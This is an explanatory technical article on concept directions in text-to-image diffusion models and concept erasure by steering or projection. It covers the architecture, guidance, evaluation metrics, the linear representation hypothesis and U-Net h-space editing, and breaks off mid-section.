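# Concept directions in text-to-image diffusion models and concept removal by steering

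## How a text-to-image diffusion model turns a prompt into an image

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts with random noise and removes some of it in each of many steps, all of which the prompt influences. Most research on these models uses Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose weights have been publicly available to download since 2022. The model represents both the prompt and the unfinished picture as long lists of numbers. Many visual concepts, such as a smile, a painter's style or nudity, correspond at least roughly to a direction among those numbers. Shifting the numbers along that direction strengthens the concept in the picture, and shifting them the opposite way weakens it.

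That observation suggests a way to remove a concept from a model. *Concept erasure* is the general name for attempts to stop a model from producing a chosen concept, whether or not they succeed. Several erasure methods subtract a concept direction, zero out the component along it, or reverse it. They act on quite different parts of the model, so it helps to know what those parts are.

### From prompt to picture

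A text encoder, a separate language network, splits a prompt such as "a harbour at night in the style of Van Gogh" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each one. This list of vectors is called the prompt embedding. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The embedding has a large effect on the picture, but the distance between two embeddings doesn't measure how similar their pictures look. In *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, Schaerf (2025) interpolated between the embeddings for a dog and for an astronomer riding a horse, and got the interior of a room.

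In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. One compresses an image into a small grid, called the latent, and the other expands the grid back into an image. The diffusion model works only on the latent, and the second network then turns the result into pixels. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so an image of 512 × 512 pixels corresponds to a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, or 16,384 numbers instead of the image's 786,432.

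For training, one takes the latent $z_0$ of a real image and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so $z_t$ ranges from an almost clean latent to almost pure noise. The denoising network takes $z_t$, $t$ and the prompt embedding $c$ and outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$ of the noise. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate. *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence* (Gallon, Jentzen and von Wurstemberger, 2024) describes the aim as giving the denoising process, at every step, about the same distribution as the noising process at the corresponding step.

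To generate an image, the sampler starts with a latent of pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current latent, and the sampler solves the equation above for a provisional clean latent and moves to a slightly less noisy $z_{t-1}$. After about 50 steps, the decoder turns the final latent into pixels. The early steps settle the composition, and the later ones mostly settle the detail. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022), which steers the sampler away from unwanted content, therefore recommends leaving at least the first five steps unsteered to preserve the picture's layout. Each step starts from the previous step's output, so a change made partway through can grow or fade.

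### The denoising network

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a U-Net. The first half of the network shrinks the latent grid in stages to a narrow middle layer, and the second half expands it again. Skip connections carry activations (the numbers a layer outputs) directly from each stage of the first half to the matching stage of the second. Some information therefore bypasses the middle layer, and edits to that layer's activations, called h-space, don't directly change it.

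Schaerf describes an experiment on what each layer contributes to the image. It generates two images in parallel and, at every step, replaces one layer's activations in the first image with those from the second. Some layers carry structure, others content, and others colour and surface, and their positions differ between models. The most critical layers are late in the first half of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but in the middle and just after it in the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

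Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, showed that diffusion models don't need a U-Net. Their diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small patches, turns each patch into a token, and passes all the tokens through a stack of blocks of equal width. A 32 × 32 latent cut into 2 × 2 patches gives 256 tokens. The largest model has 28 blocks and represents each token with 1,152 numbers. The transformer has no narrow middle layer, so it has no h-space. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes transformers as having replaced the U-Net in advanced diffusion models.

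The prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers. Let $h_i$ be the activation vector of image patch $i$ and $c_j$ the embedding vector of token $j$. Three learned matrices produce a query from the patch and a key and a value from each token:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i,\qquad k_j = W_K c_j,\qquad v_j = W_V c_j$$

The layer takes the dot product of the patch's query with every key, divides by $\sqrt{d}$ (where $d$ is the length of the query), and uses the softmax function to convert the results into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to 1. The output is the weighted average $o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, which the network passes through one more linear map and adds to $h_i$. A patch of night sky might put weight 0.6 on "Gogh", 0.3 on "night" and 0.1 on everything else, so its output would consist mostly of the value vector of "Gogh". A word's key determines which patches it affects, and its value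 determines what it adds to them. Both are linear functions of the prompt embedding, so editing $W_K$ and $W_V$ is a convenient way to change a word's effect.

Many newer models have no separate cross-attention layers for text. Stable Diffusion 3 uses joint attention, in which text tokens and image tokens sit in one sequence and attend to one another, with separate weights for each type. The text vectors therefore change from block to block. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) points out that most erasure methods were developed for the U-Net and do not carry over directly to Stable Diffusion 3 or to FLUX.1-dev, a transformer from the company Black Forest Labs. At least one transformer-based model, PixArt-α, does use cross-attention for text, although *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes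 such models in general as having no explicit cross-attention.

### Classifier-free guidance

Most text-to-image models amplify the effect of the prompt with a device from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training one randomly replaces some of the prompts with an empty one, $\varnothing$, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each sampling step the network computes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

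$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

With $s=1$ this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. With $s>1$ the sampler overshoots in the direction of the prompt, which buys fidelity at the cost of variety. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$, so their $w$ is $s-1$. It is worth checking which convention a paper uses before comparing strengths.)

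The bracketed difference is a kind of concept direction, which the network recomputes at every step. If both predictions were exact, it would be proportional to the gradient of the log-probability of the prompt given the noisy image. Ho and Salimans point out that for real networks it is in general not the gradient of any classifier. It still works well enough that users also apply it in reverse, by putting an unwanted concept in place of $\varnothing$ as a "negative prompt" so that the sampler moves away from it.

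### Vectors, projections and low-rank changes

A vector is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow from the origin. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. It is zero when the arrows are perpendicular, or *orthogonal*. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both arrows gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose an activation is $v=(5,0)$ and a concept direction is $d=(0.6,0.8)$, which has length 1. Then $v\cdot d=3$, so $v$ has a component of 3 along $d$, and its orthogonal projection onto $d$ is $3d=(1.8,2.4)$. Projecting the concept out means subtracting exactly that:

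$$v-(v\cdot d)\,d=(3.2,-2.4)$$

The dot product of the result with $d$ is $1.92-1.92=0$. Subtracting a fixed steering vector instead can remove too little or too much. Subtracting $2d$ gives $(3.8,-1.6)$, which still has a component of 1 along $d$, while subtracting $5d$ gives $(2,-4)$, whose component of −2 points the opposite way along $d$. Projection removes whatever component each activation has along $d$, but subtraction uses a fixed strength, and a strength that suits one activation can be wrong for another.

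Both operations have side effects. If the first coordinate encoded another concept, with direction $e=(1,0)$, projecting out $d$ would have reduced that concept's value from 5 to 3.2, because $e$ and $d$ are not orthogonal ($e\cdot d=0.6$).

When one direction does not capture a concept, one can project out a subspace, which is the set of all vectors that can be built by scaling and adding a few given vectors. To do this, one chooses mutually orthogonal directions $u_1,\dots,u_k$ of length 1 that span the subspace and subtracts $\sum_i (v\cdot u_i)u_i$ from $v$. Removing two such directions in a plane leaves only the zero vector, while removing ten from a 768-dimensional space leaves 758 dimensions.

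Other methods change the weights instead of the activations. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds the product of two matrices to a weight matrix $W$, giving $W'=W+\alpha BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. When $r=1$, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$, so the output for an input $x$ becomes $Wx+\alpha(a\cdot x)\,b$. The layer adds output along $b$ in proportion to how far $x$ points along $a$. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a change of rank 4 means training 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824, and $\alpha$ can still be adjusted after training. Some activation edits are equivalent to weight edits. If an activation feeds straight into a linear layer, projecting out $d$ beforehand has the same effect as replacing $W$ with $W-(Wd)d^{\top}$, a rank-one change.

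### Benchmarks and metrics

An erasure method has to remove the target concept and leave everything else unchanged, and researchers measure these two goals separately. For nudity, *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) follows a common protocol. It tests removal by running a nudity detector on images generated from the I2P prompts, and it tests whether other content is preserved by computing the CLIP score for images generated from COCO captions, which describe everyday photographs.

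I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), from Schramowski and colleagues, contains 4,703 prompts that Stable Diffusion users wrote, in seven categories such as hate, violence and sexual content. With ten images per prompt, classifiers flagged 39% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's output as inappropriate, and between 34% and 52% depending on the category. Yet a text filter rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. Nobody wrote these prompts to defeat an erasure method, so papers such as *Empty SPACE* (2026) add adversarial collections.

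NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. Its counts depend heavily on which parts one includes. For unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, at a confidence threshold of 0.6, *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) reports 283 female breasts and 32 genitalia, but also 169 armpits, 172 bellies and 81 feet. The last three make up more than half of the 818 detections. (Its "Total" column gives 406, so it presumably counts something else, perhaps images.) *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) also counts feet, armpits and bellies as nudity, whereas Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. A total of the broader kind could fall by half with no change in anything most people would call nudity, and it would fall to zero if the model produced only featureless grey images.

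Q16 covers the wider range of offensive content. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it by tuning CLIP on a database of 2,941 images that people had rated for moral content. It reached 96.3% accuracy in cross-validation on the same database, which is weaker evidence than a test on generated images would be. They deliberately made it conservative, and its classifications reflect the norms of the people who rated the images. This matters on I2P, where the strongest setting of *Safe Latent Diffusion* still left 9% of images flagged, which is about the false positive rate its developers estimated for the classifier. Combined scores below about 9% therefore provide little information.

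The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its text. CLIP turns each into a single vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) sets negative values to zero and multiplies the result by 2.5. Erasure papers seem mostly to report the cosine itself or 100 times the cosine, so 0.30 and 30 can mean the same thing. In the *CLIPScore* tests, a correct caption scored higher than one with a single wrong noun phrase 87.2% of the time. That is good for a rough check, but about one such error in eight went undetected.

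FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception turns every image into a feature vector; one fits a Gaussian to each set, with means $\mu_r,\mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r,\Sigma_g$, and computes, as *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) sets out,

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

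A lower FID is supposed to mean better images, but FID compares only the means and covariances of image features. *What FID Hides* (2026) demonstrates this limit on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Feature vectors drawn at random from the fitted Gaussian scored 1.157, better than the 2.517 scored by held-out real photographs. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) adds that the choice of resizing method or JPEG compression can shift the result, and that FID can disagree with human judgement. For example, the strongest setting of *Safe Latent Diffusion* worsened FID from 14.43 to 18.76, yet about 64% of users judged its images as good as the originals or better. Because FID summarises thousands of images together, it is also poorly suited to detecting the loss of one painter's style.

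LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by the activations they cause in a pretrained vision network, and a lower score means the images are more alike. In erasure work, the two images are usually generated from the same prompt and starting noise, one before the edit and one after. A low score is good for a retained concept, which is one that the erasure should leave intact. But LPIPS measures only how much the image changed, so a different but equally good picture of a harbour would still score badly.

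These numbers also depend on the underlying model, and much of the work from 2026 still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net from 2022. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calls it the most widely used model in earlier erasure studies. Newer papers also test other models. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares its method with 15 others on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and with 11 on Stable Diffusion 3, and *TEA* (2026) shows results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 and on FLUX.1-dev. A result from one model is weak evidence about another, even a closely related one. *AEGIS* (2026) moved several methods from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1, which is also a U-Net but has a different text encoder and different training data. Two older methods became slightly better at removing nudity, probably because the developers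 of 2.1 had already filtered such images out of the training set. The AEGIS method became worse at removing nudity, and every method became less robust at removing Van Gogh's style.

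## Three meanings of "a concept is a direction"

The statement that a visual concept "is a direction" in a diffusion model can mean three different things:

- Reading: a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that someone trains on the model's activations, can detect the concept.
- Changing: adding a vector to the activations makes the concept stronger or weaker in the picture.
- Removing: after one projects the vector out of the activations, the model no longer draws the concept.

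A method that erases a concept by its direction works only if removing the direction removes the concept. It is easier to show that the direction can be used to read or change the concept, but this doesn't establish removal.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these claims are called the linear representation hypothesis, which is roughly the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, nearly all of them from 2023 or later. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, and it has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form covers only some features, which makes it very hard to refute, because one can always reply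 that a counterexample isn't one of them.

Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset, and to specify whether it means that a linear predictor can recover the feature from the activations or that the network uses that representation to produce its output. A well-known version of the claim by Park and colleagues (2024) requires that the differences between matched examples lie in a shared subspace, that a probe can measure the concept, and that a steering vector can modify it, but none of these conditions amounts to removing the concept.

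Most of this work concerns language models. For images, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish three kinds of linearity. Under linear separability, a linear classifier can sort the embeddings by concept. Under directional linearity, changing only the concept always moves the embedding along the same line, though perhaps by different amounts. Additive linearity requires the same vector every time, length included. (Steering with one fixed vector at one fixed strength tacitly assumes something close to additive linearity.)

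They tested directional linearity in 46 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector. None was a diffusion model. For the step from "two" to "three", they used four groups of images, showing handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each group, they paired similar images of two and three and measured how well the difference between each pair's vectors lined up with the average difference for the other pairs. Across ten concepts, the alignment beat a random baseline in 99.1% of cases within a group, but a direction from one group beat the baseline in another group in only 52.2% of cases. The cross-group figure was 99.3% for dog against horse and 18.3% for dry against wet.

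Directions from different groups can beat the baseline even when they are only slightly similar. In a CLIP image encoder, every cross-group comparison for two and three beat it, but one had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08. If diffusion models behave the same way, a nudity direction found in photographs may be a poor guide to nudity in line drawings.

### The best probe and the mean difference

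Two common ways to get a direction from labelled examples are to subtract the mean activation without the concept from the mean activation with it, and to train a linear classifier and take its weights. The two directions can be quite different. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the mean difference depends only on the centres of the two classes, while logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, uses all the examples to optimise the classification.

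Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for how much a face smiles and one for how bright the picture is. Within each class both have variance 1, and they correlate at 0.8. The mean for smiling faces differs from the mean for other faces by $\delta=(1,0)$, so on average smiling faces are no brighter. The best linear probe in this setting is Fisher's linear discriminant, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use as a correction to the mean difference:

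$$w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}2.78\\-2.22\end{pmatrix}$$

The probe points about 39 degrees away from the mean difference because it subtracts some of the brightness. Brightness alone is no evidence of a smile, but bright pictures tend to have a high smile coordinate whether or not the face smiles. The subtraction cancels this shared variation. If both classes are normally distributed and equally common, the smile coordinate alone classifies 69% of images correctly, and the probe classifies 80%.

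Suppose that the later layers use the smile coordinate to render the smile and the brightness coordinate to set the brightness. Adding $(1,0)$ gives one unit more smile and changes nothing else. Getting the same smile by moving along the probe direction requires adding $(1,-0.8)$, which also darkens the picture by 0.8 standard deviations. So the probe direction is best for reading the smile but worse than $(1,0)$ for changing it.

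The probe direction is also worse for removing the concept. After projecting it out of every activation, the class means still differ by $(0.39,0.49)$, and a new probe would still classify 59% of images correctly. Projecting out the mean difference leaves only brightness, which has the same distribution in both classes, so a new probe could do no better than chance.

This doesn't make the mean difference the right choice in general, because the result for changing the concept depends on an assumption about the later layers. If those layers drew the smile from the smile coordinate minus 0.8 times the brightness, a step along the probe direction would produce 28% more smile than an equally long step along the mean difference. Class statistics can't show how the later layers use these coordinates, so finding out requires intervening on the network.

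Marks and Tegmark did this in language models, with directions for the truth of simple statements. Mean-difference probes classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and their directions had more effect on the output. *MURANO* (2026) reproduced the mean-difference intervention, with effect scores of 0.88 on false statements and 0.98 on true ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original. In line with these results, later work such as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the plain mean difference to trace causes and the corrected direction only to measure accuracy. The mean difference may not have the same advantage in image generators.

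Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, although both are stored as lists of numbers. Recording the smile coordinate in half-units would double every value, so the displacement $(1,0)$ would become $(2,0)$, but the probe's weight would fall from 2.78 to 1.39. They also point out that adding a vector uses its length, while projecting it out uses only its direction. The two kinds of experiment therefore test different claims, even if both start from the same list of numbers.

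*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose vectors are not orthogonal. A probe that reads "cat" without interference has to be perpendicular to the "happy" vector, so it can't point along the "cat" vector.

### Reading without changing, changing without removing

In language models, too, a readable direction can have little or no effect. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a direction whose probe scored 0.632, significantly above chance, yet removing it did not change the model's behaviour. Neither did removing a direction that scored 0.710 in another model. Removing a direction that scored 0.778 in a third model reduced the behaviour by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish what score is needed for an effect, but a score significantly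 above chance was clearly not enough.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a truth probe with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. Deleting 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. Deleting 54 shared features flipped 27%. The probe-only features had some effect on the answers, but deleting them shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as deleting the shared features did. The study is a small preprint on one model.

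A direction can also change a concept reliably even if other things also produce that concept. Suppose a U-Net draws a smile whenever $a+b$ exceeds 1, where $a\ge 0$ is the component along the direction in the middle layer and $b\ge 0$ arrives through a skip connection. Adding 2 to $a$ produces a smile every time. Projecting out the direction sets $a$ to 0, but the smile remains whenever $b$ exceeds 1. An experimenter who only added the vector would see it work every time and would not learn that $b$ can also produce a smile.

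### Probes and interventions in diffusion models

*Beyond Surface Statistics*, by Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), is an early study of both reading and changing concepts in a diffusion model. They trained linear probes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to recover the outline of the main object and the depth of the scene. The probes read the output of the self-attention layers, through which image patches exchange information. The labels came from running other networks on the finished images.

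On 371 test images, the predicted outlines had an average Dice score (an overlap measure from 0 to 1) of 0.85, against 0.30 for the best probe on a randomised copy of the model. The average depth error was 0.47, against at least 0.95 for the randomised copy. Probes could predict the outline almost as well after 5 of the 15 denoising steps, when a person would still see mostly noise.

They then tried to move the object. For the first five steps, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched an outline shifted by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. The prompt and starting noise stayed the same. The object in the new image overlapped the shifted outline with a median Dice score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original image. A similar intervention on depth reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

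This is good evidence that the probed activations affect the picture. But the intervention changed each patch differently, unlike adding one fixed steering vector. For a two-class linear probe, the gradient at every patch lies along a single direction, but its size and sign vary from patch to patch, and the optimiser also rescales each coordinate. The experiment also didn't test removal, since it moved objects instead of trying to stop the model from drawing them.

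Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to ordinary steering in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* They generated images of people from prompts that left gender, age and race open, classified the images by these attributes, and trained logistic-regression probes on each layer's activations, averaged over the image. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they chose the two to four self-attention layers with the most accurate probes. They scaled each probe's weights to length 1 and added a multiple of that vector after the first 15 steps.

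To reduce bias, they picked the attribute to steer towards at random for each batch. The distance between the resulting gender distribution and the target fell from 0.564 to 0.087. In a separate comparison within the same blocks, steering after self-attention gave a distance of 0.085, while steering after cross-attention gave 0.365. The probes were also less accurate after cross-attention. The method also worked on FLUX, where steering towards women raised their share from 61% to 98%, and steering towards men raised theirs from 39% to 95%.

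So probe weights can work as steering vectors, and in these tests probe accuracy was a useful guide to where to steer. In the larger Stable Diffusion XL, steering the 20 self-attention layers with the highest probe accuracy, out of 70, turned 83% of images of "the USA president" into images of Barack Obama, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 reached 91%, but the images resembled the originals much less. These results are consistent with the smile example, in which the probe direction increases the smile but also darkens the picture. Zaleska and colleagues compared their method with other debiasing techniques, so their results don't show whether a mean difference at the same layers would have worked better.

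Their experiments shift an attribute that the prompt leaves open, whereas erasure usually has to work against a prompt that asks for the concept. The network's activations differ between these two situations. Probes had 57% to 89% accuracy (chance was 50%) in distinguishing activations under "a photo of a person" from activations under prompts that named an attribute. However, steering vectors from explicit prompts reduced gender bias about as well as vectors from open ones (0.087 against 0.089). The same vector may therefore be useful in both situations, but these experiments tested changing an attribute, not erasing a concept.

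### The argument for erasure by direction

Inferring "projecting out the direction erases the concept" from "this concept has a direction" requires several premises. Each is a claim about a particular model, layer, concept and range of images, so it can hold for Van Gogh's style and fail for nudity in the same network.

1. A direction reads the concept. This is false if a linear probe does no better on new images than a probe on a randomised copy of the network, or if it works on photographs and fails on paintings. A poor result may also mean that the experimenter chose the wrong label. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes on a network trained on the board game Othello did badly at "black or white" (62–75%) but reached 99% at "mine or yours".

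2. The same direction causes the concept. The evidence against this would be that a shift along the direction affects the concept no more than an equally long shift in a random direction, or that it works only at strengths that ruin the picture. Strictly speaking, erasure could do without the probe and find a causal direction by trial and error, but many methods rely on labelled examples to choose the direction.

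3. Nothing else in that layer carries the concept. To challenge this, one projects out the direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and checks whether the later layers respond to anything the probe finds. If the new probe is linear, its failure shows only linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor beats a constant guess. The later layers are not linear, and they might still recover a concept that follows a curve through activation space.

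4. No other layer or input supplies it. The premise fails if the layer no longer carries the concept and the picture still shows it. Possible routes include skip connections, other cross-attention layers, the starting noise and the partly denoised latent from the previous step. Zaleska and colleagues think that when the prompt leaves gender open, self-attention settles it from cues in the starting noise. If so, an edit that only removes gender from the prompt embedding would miss it.

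5. Other concepts do not need the direction. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a condition of this kind in its definition of a concept direction: adding the vector must leave the probabilities of other attributes unchanged. Damage to retained concepts would refute the premise, for example if erasing Van Gogh also flattened the brushwork in pictures after Monet. Taken literally, even a tiny change would count, so a fair test needs a tolerance that the experimenter fixes in advance and a comparison with projecting out random directions.

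## Directions in the U-Net bottleneck

Much of the early search for concept directions focused on the U-Net's bottleneck, its narrow middle layer. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, reported that shifting the activations there could add a smile to a face without retraining, and they called these activations h-space. Their U-Nets took no text prompt, and each generated one kind of image: celebrity faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms or faces from artworks. Most other work on h-space dates from 2023 and uses similar models. Transformers have since replaced the U-Net in most new image generators, so these results are partly of historical interest, but papers from 2026 still build on them.

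### Why an ordinary shift cancels itself

The simplest way to edit a picture would be to shift the network's noise estimate at every step. This has little effect, because the sampler uses the estimate twice. DDIM, the deterministic sampler in these experiments, computes

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t+D_t,\qquad P_t=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad D_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta$$

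Here $P_t$ is the provisional clean image, and $D_t$ puts back enough of the estimated noise to reach the next noise level. (These models work directly on pixels, so $z_t$ is the noisy image itself.) Adding $\Delta\epsilon$ to the noise estimate changes the two terms in opposite directions:

$$\Delta z_{t-1}=\left(-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\right)\Delta\epsilon$$

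If $\bar\alpha$ rises from 0.50 to 0.52 in this step, the bracket comes to $-0.721+0.693=-0.028$, so about 96% of the change cancels.

Kwon and colleagues avoid this with an *asymmetric reverse process*, or Asyrp. They add a shift $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck activations $h_t$ and use the resulting noise estimate only in $P_t$, while $D_t$ keeps the original estimate:

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t(h_t+\Delta h_t)+D_t(h_t)$$

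In the example, the same change in the noise estimate now has about 25 times the effect on the next image. This requires a second pass through the U-Net at every step, because the sampler needs one estimate with the shift and one without.

The asymmetry is helpful but not essential. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) applied the shift to both terms and still got clear edits, though weaker ones than with Asyrp. This is compatible with the algebra, since a remainder of 0.028 per step can add up over many steps. They also mostly used a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, which makes the coefficient in $D_t$ smaller and, in the example, roughly doubles the remainder to 0.055.

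To edit a real photograph, Asyrp first runs DDIM backwards to find the starting noise that would reproduce it, then generates the image again with the shift. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), which builds on Asyrp, describes three stages. The sampler first applies the asymmetric update until a chosen step $t_{\text{edit}}$, then continues with ordinary DDIM. After a later step $t_{\text{boost}}$, it adds a little fresh noise at each step, which is meant to improve image quality. The shift comes early because the early steps determine the picture's high-level content.

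A small convolutional module produces the shift, and training adjusts only that module. For a smile, $\Delta T$ is the difference between CLIP's text vectors for "smiling face" and "face", and $\Delta I$ is the difference between its image vectors for the edited and original pictures. The main loss term is 1 minus the cosine similarity of $\Delta I$ and $\Delta T$, which is smallest when the two point in the same direction. A second term penalises the average absolute difference between the two pictures. Each new attribute needs its own training run, and the result depends on CLIP. If CLIP's vectors for smiling faces also tend to encode youth, only the penalty on changing the picture discourages the module from making the face younger as well.

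### Four claimed properties

Kwon and colleagues claimed four properties for h-space:

- Homogeneity: the same shift changes the same attribute in every image.
- Linearity: a larger shift makes a proportionally larger change, and the sum of two shifts makes both changes.
- Robustness: shifting the activations does not degrade the image.
- Consistency across timesteps: the direction for an attribute stays about the same throughout denoising.

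Homogeneity has the best support. Haas and colleagues took the difference between the activations for a smiling and an unsmiling person, added a fifth of it to the activations for someone else, and got a smile. Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, tested something similar in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which can generate far more than faces. They learned vectors for "man" and "woman" from prompts about a person, none of which mentioned a doctor or a secretary, then added one of the two vectors at random while generating portraits of 36 professions. On a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 when every image shows the same gender, the imbalance fell from 0.68 to 0.17 on average. For a single profession, those values would mean that 84% and 58.5% of the images show one gender. Secretaries remained fairly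 unbalanced at 0.36.

The code repository *asyrp extension* reproduced the edits and their linearity, including a smooth change in a smile as the strength went from −1 to 1. It did not reproduce the published CLIP-based scores. For turning a face into a Neanderthal, the replication got 0.913 and 0.952, compared with 0.805 in the original. Haas and colleagues also combined changes of expression, pose, age and glasses in one face. But an edit that changes the target attribute linearly can still have side effects. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) scaled an Asyrp smile direction from −2 to 2. The smile grew, but the person's identity, hairstyle and apparent gender also changed.

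Robustness holds only within a range of strengths. Haas and colleagues compared semantic directions with random ones of the same length. The random directions barely changed the picture at small scales and quickly ruined it at larger ones.

The least settled question is whether directions stay consistent across timesteps. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), the h-space activations for different artists formed separate clusters at every noise level tested in a latent diffusion model. This supports the idea that style is readable there throughout denoising, but the clusters could still move from step to step. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026) compared the directions themselves, using labelled photographs with different amounts of added noise. In a U-Net trained on the small CIFAR-10 images, directions from low noise levels lined up with those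 from intermediate levels but poorly with those from high levels.

The poor match may come from using noised photographs to collect the high-noise activations. The added noise hides most of the photograph, and a linear probe identified its class barely better than chance. When the same network was generating an image, a probe could predict the class of the finished image even at high noise. A consistent class direction could therefore exist early in generation without showing up in noised photographs.

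### Finding directions without a training run for each concept

Haas and colleagues looked for directions without CLIP-based training. Their model generates 256 × 256 images of faces, and its bottleneck at each denoising step is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers per cell, or 32,768 in total. They generated many random faces, saved these activations, and ran a principal component analysis at each step to find the orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most. The first components from all the steps together form one editing direction, the second components form another, and so on. Several of these directions changed pose, gender, age or smile. The components were harder to interpret in models trained on pictures of churches and bedrooms, where layouts vary more.

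Principal components mostly produced global changes. The smile was the only local one they observed, and none closed the eyes, for instance. To find local changes, Haas and colleagues asked which small shifts of $h_t$ change the noise estimate most for one particular face. The answer comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives

$$J_t=\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(z_t,h_t)}{\partial h_t}$$

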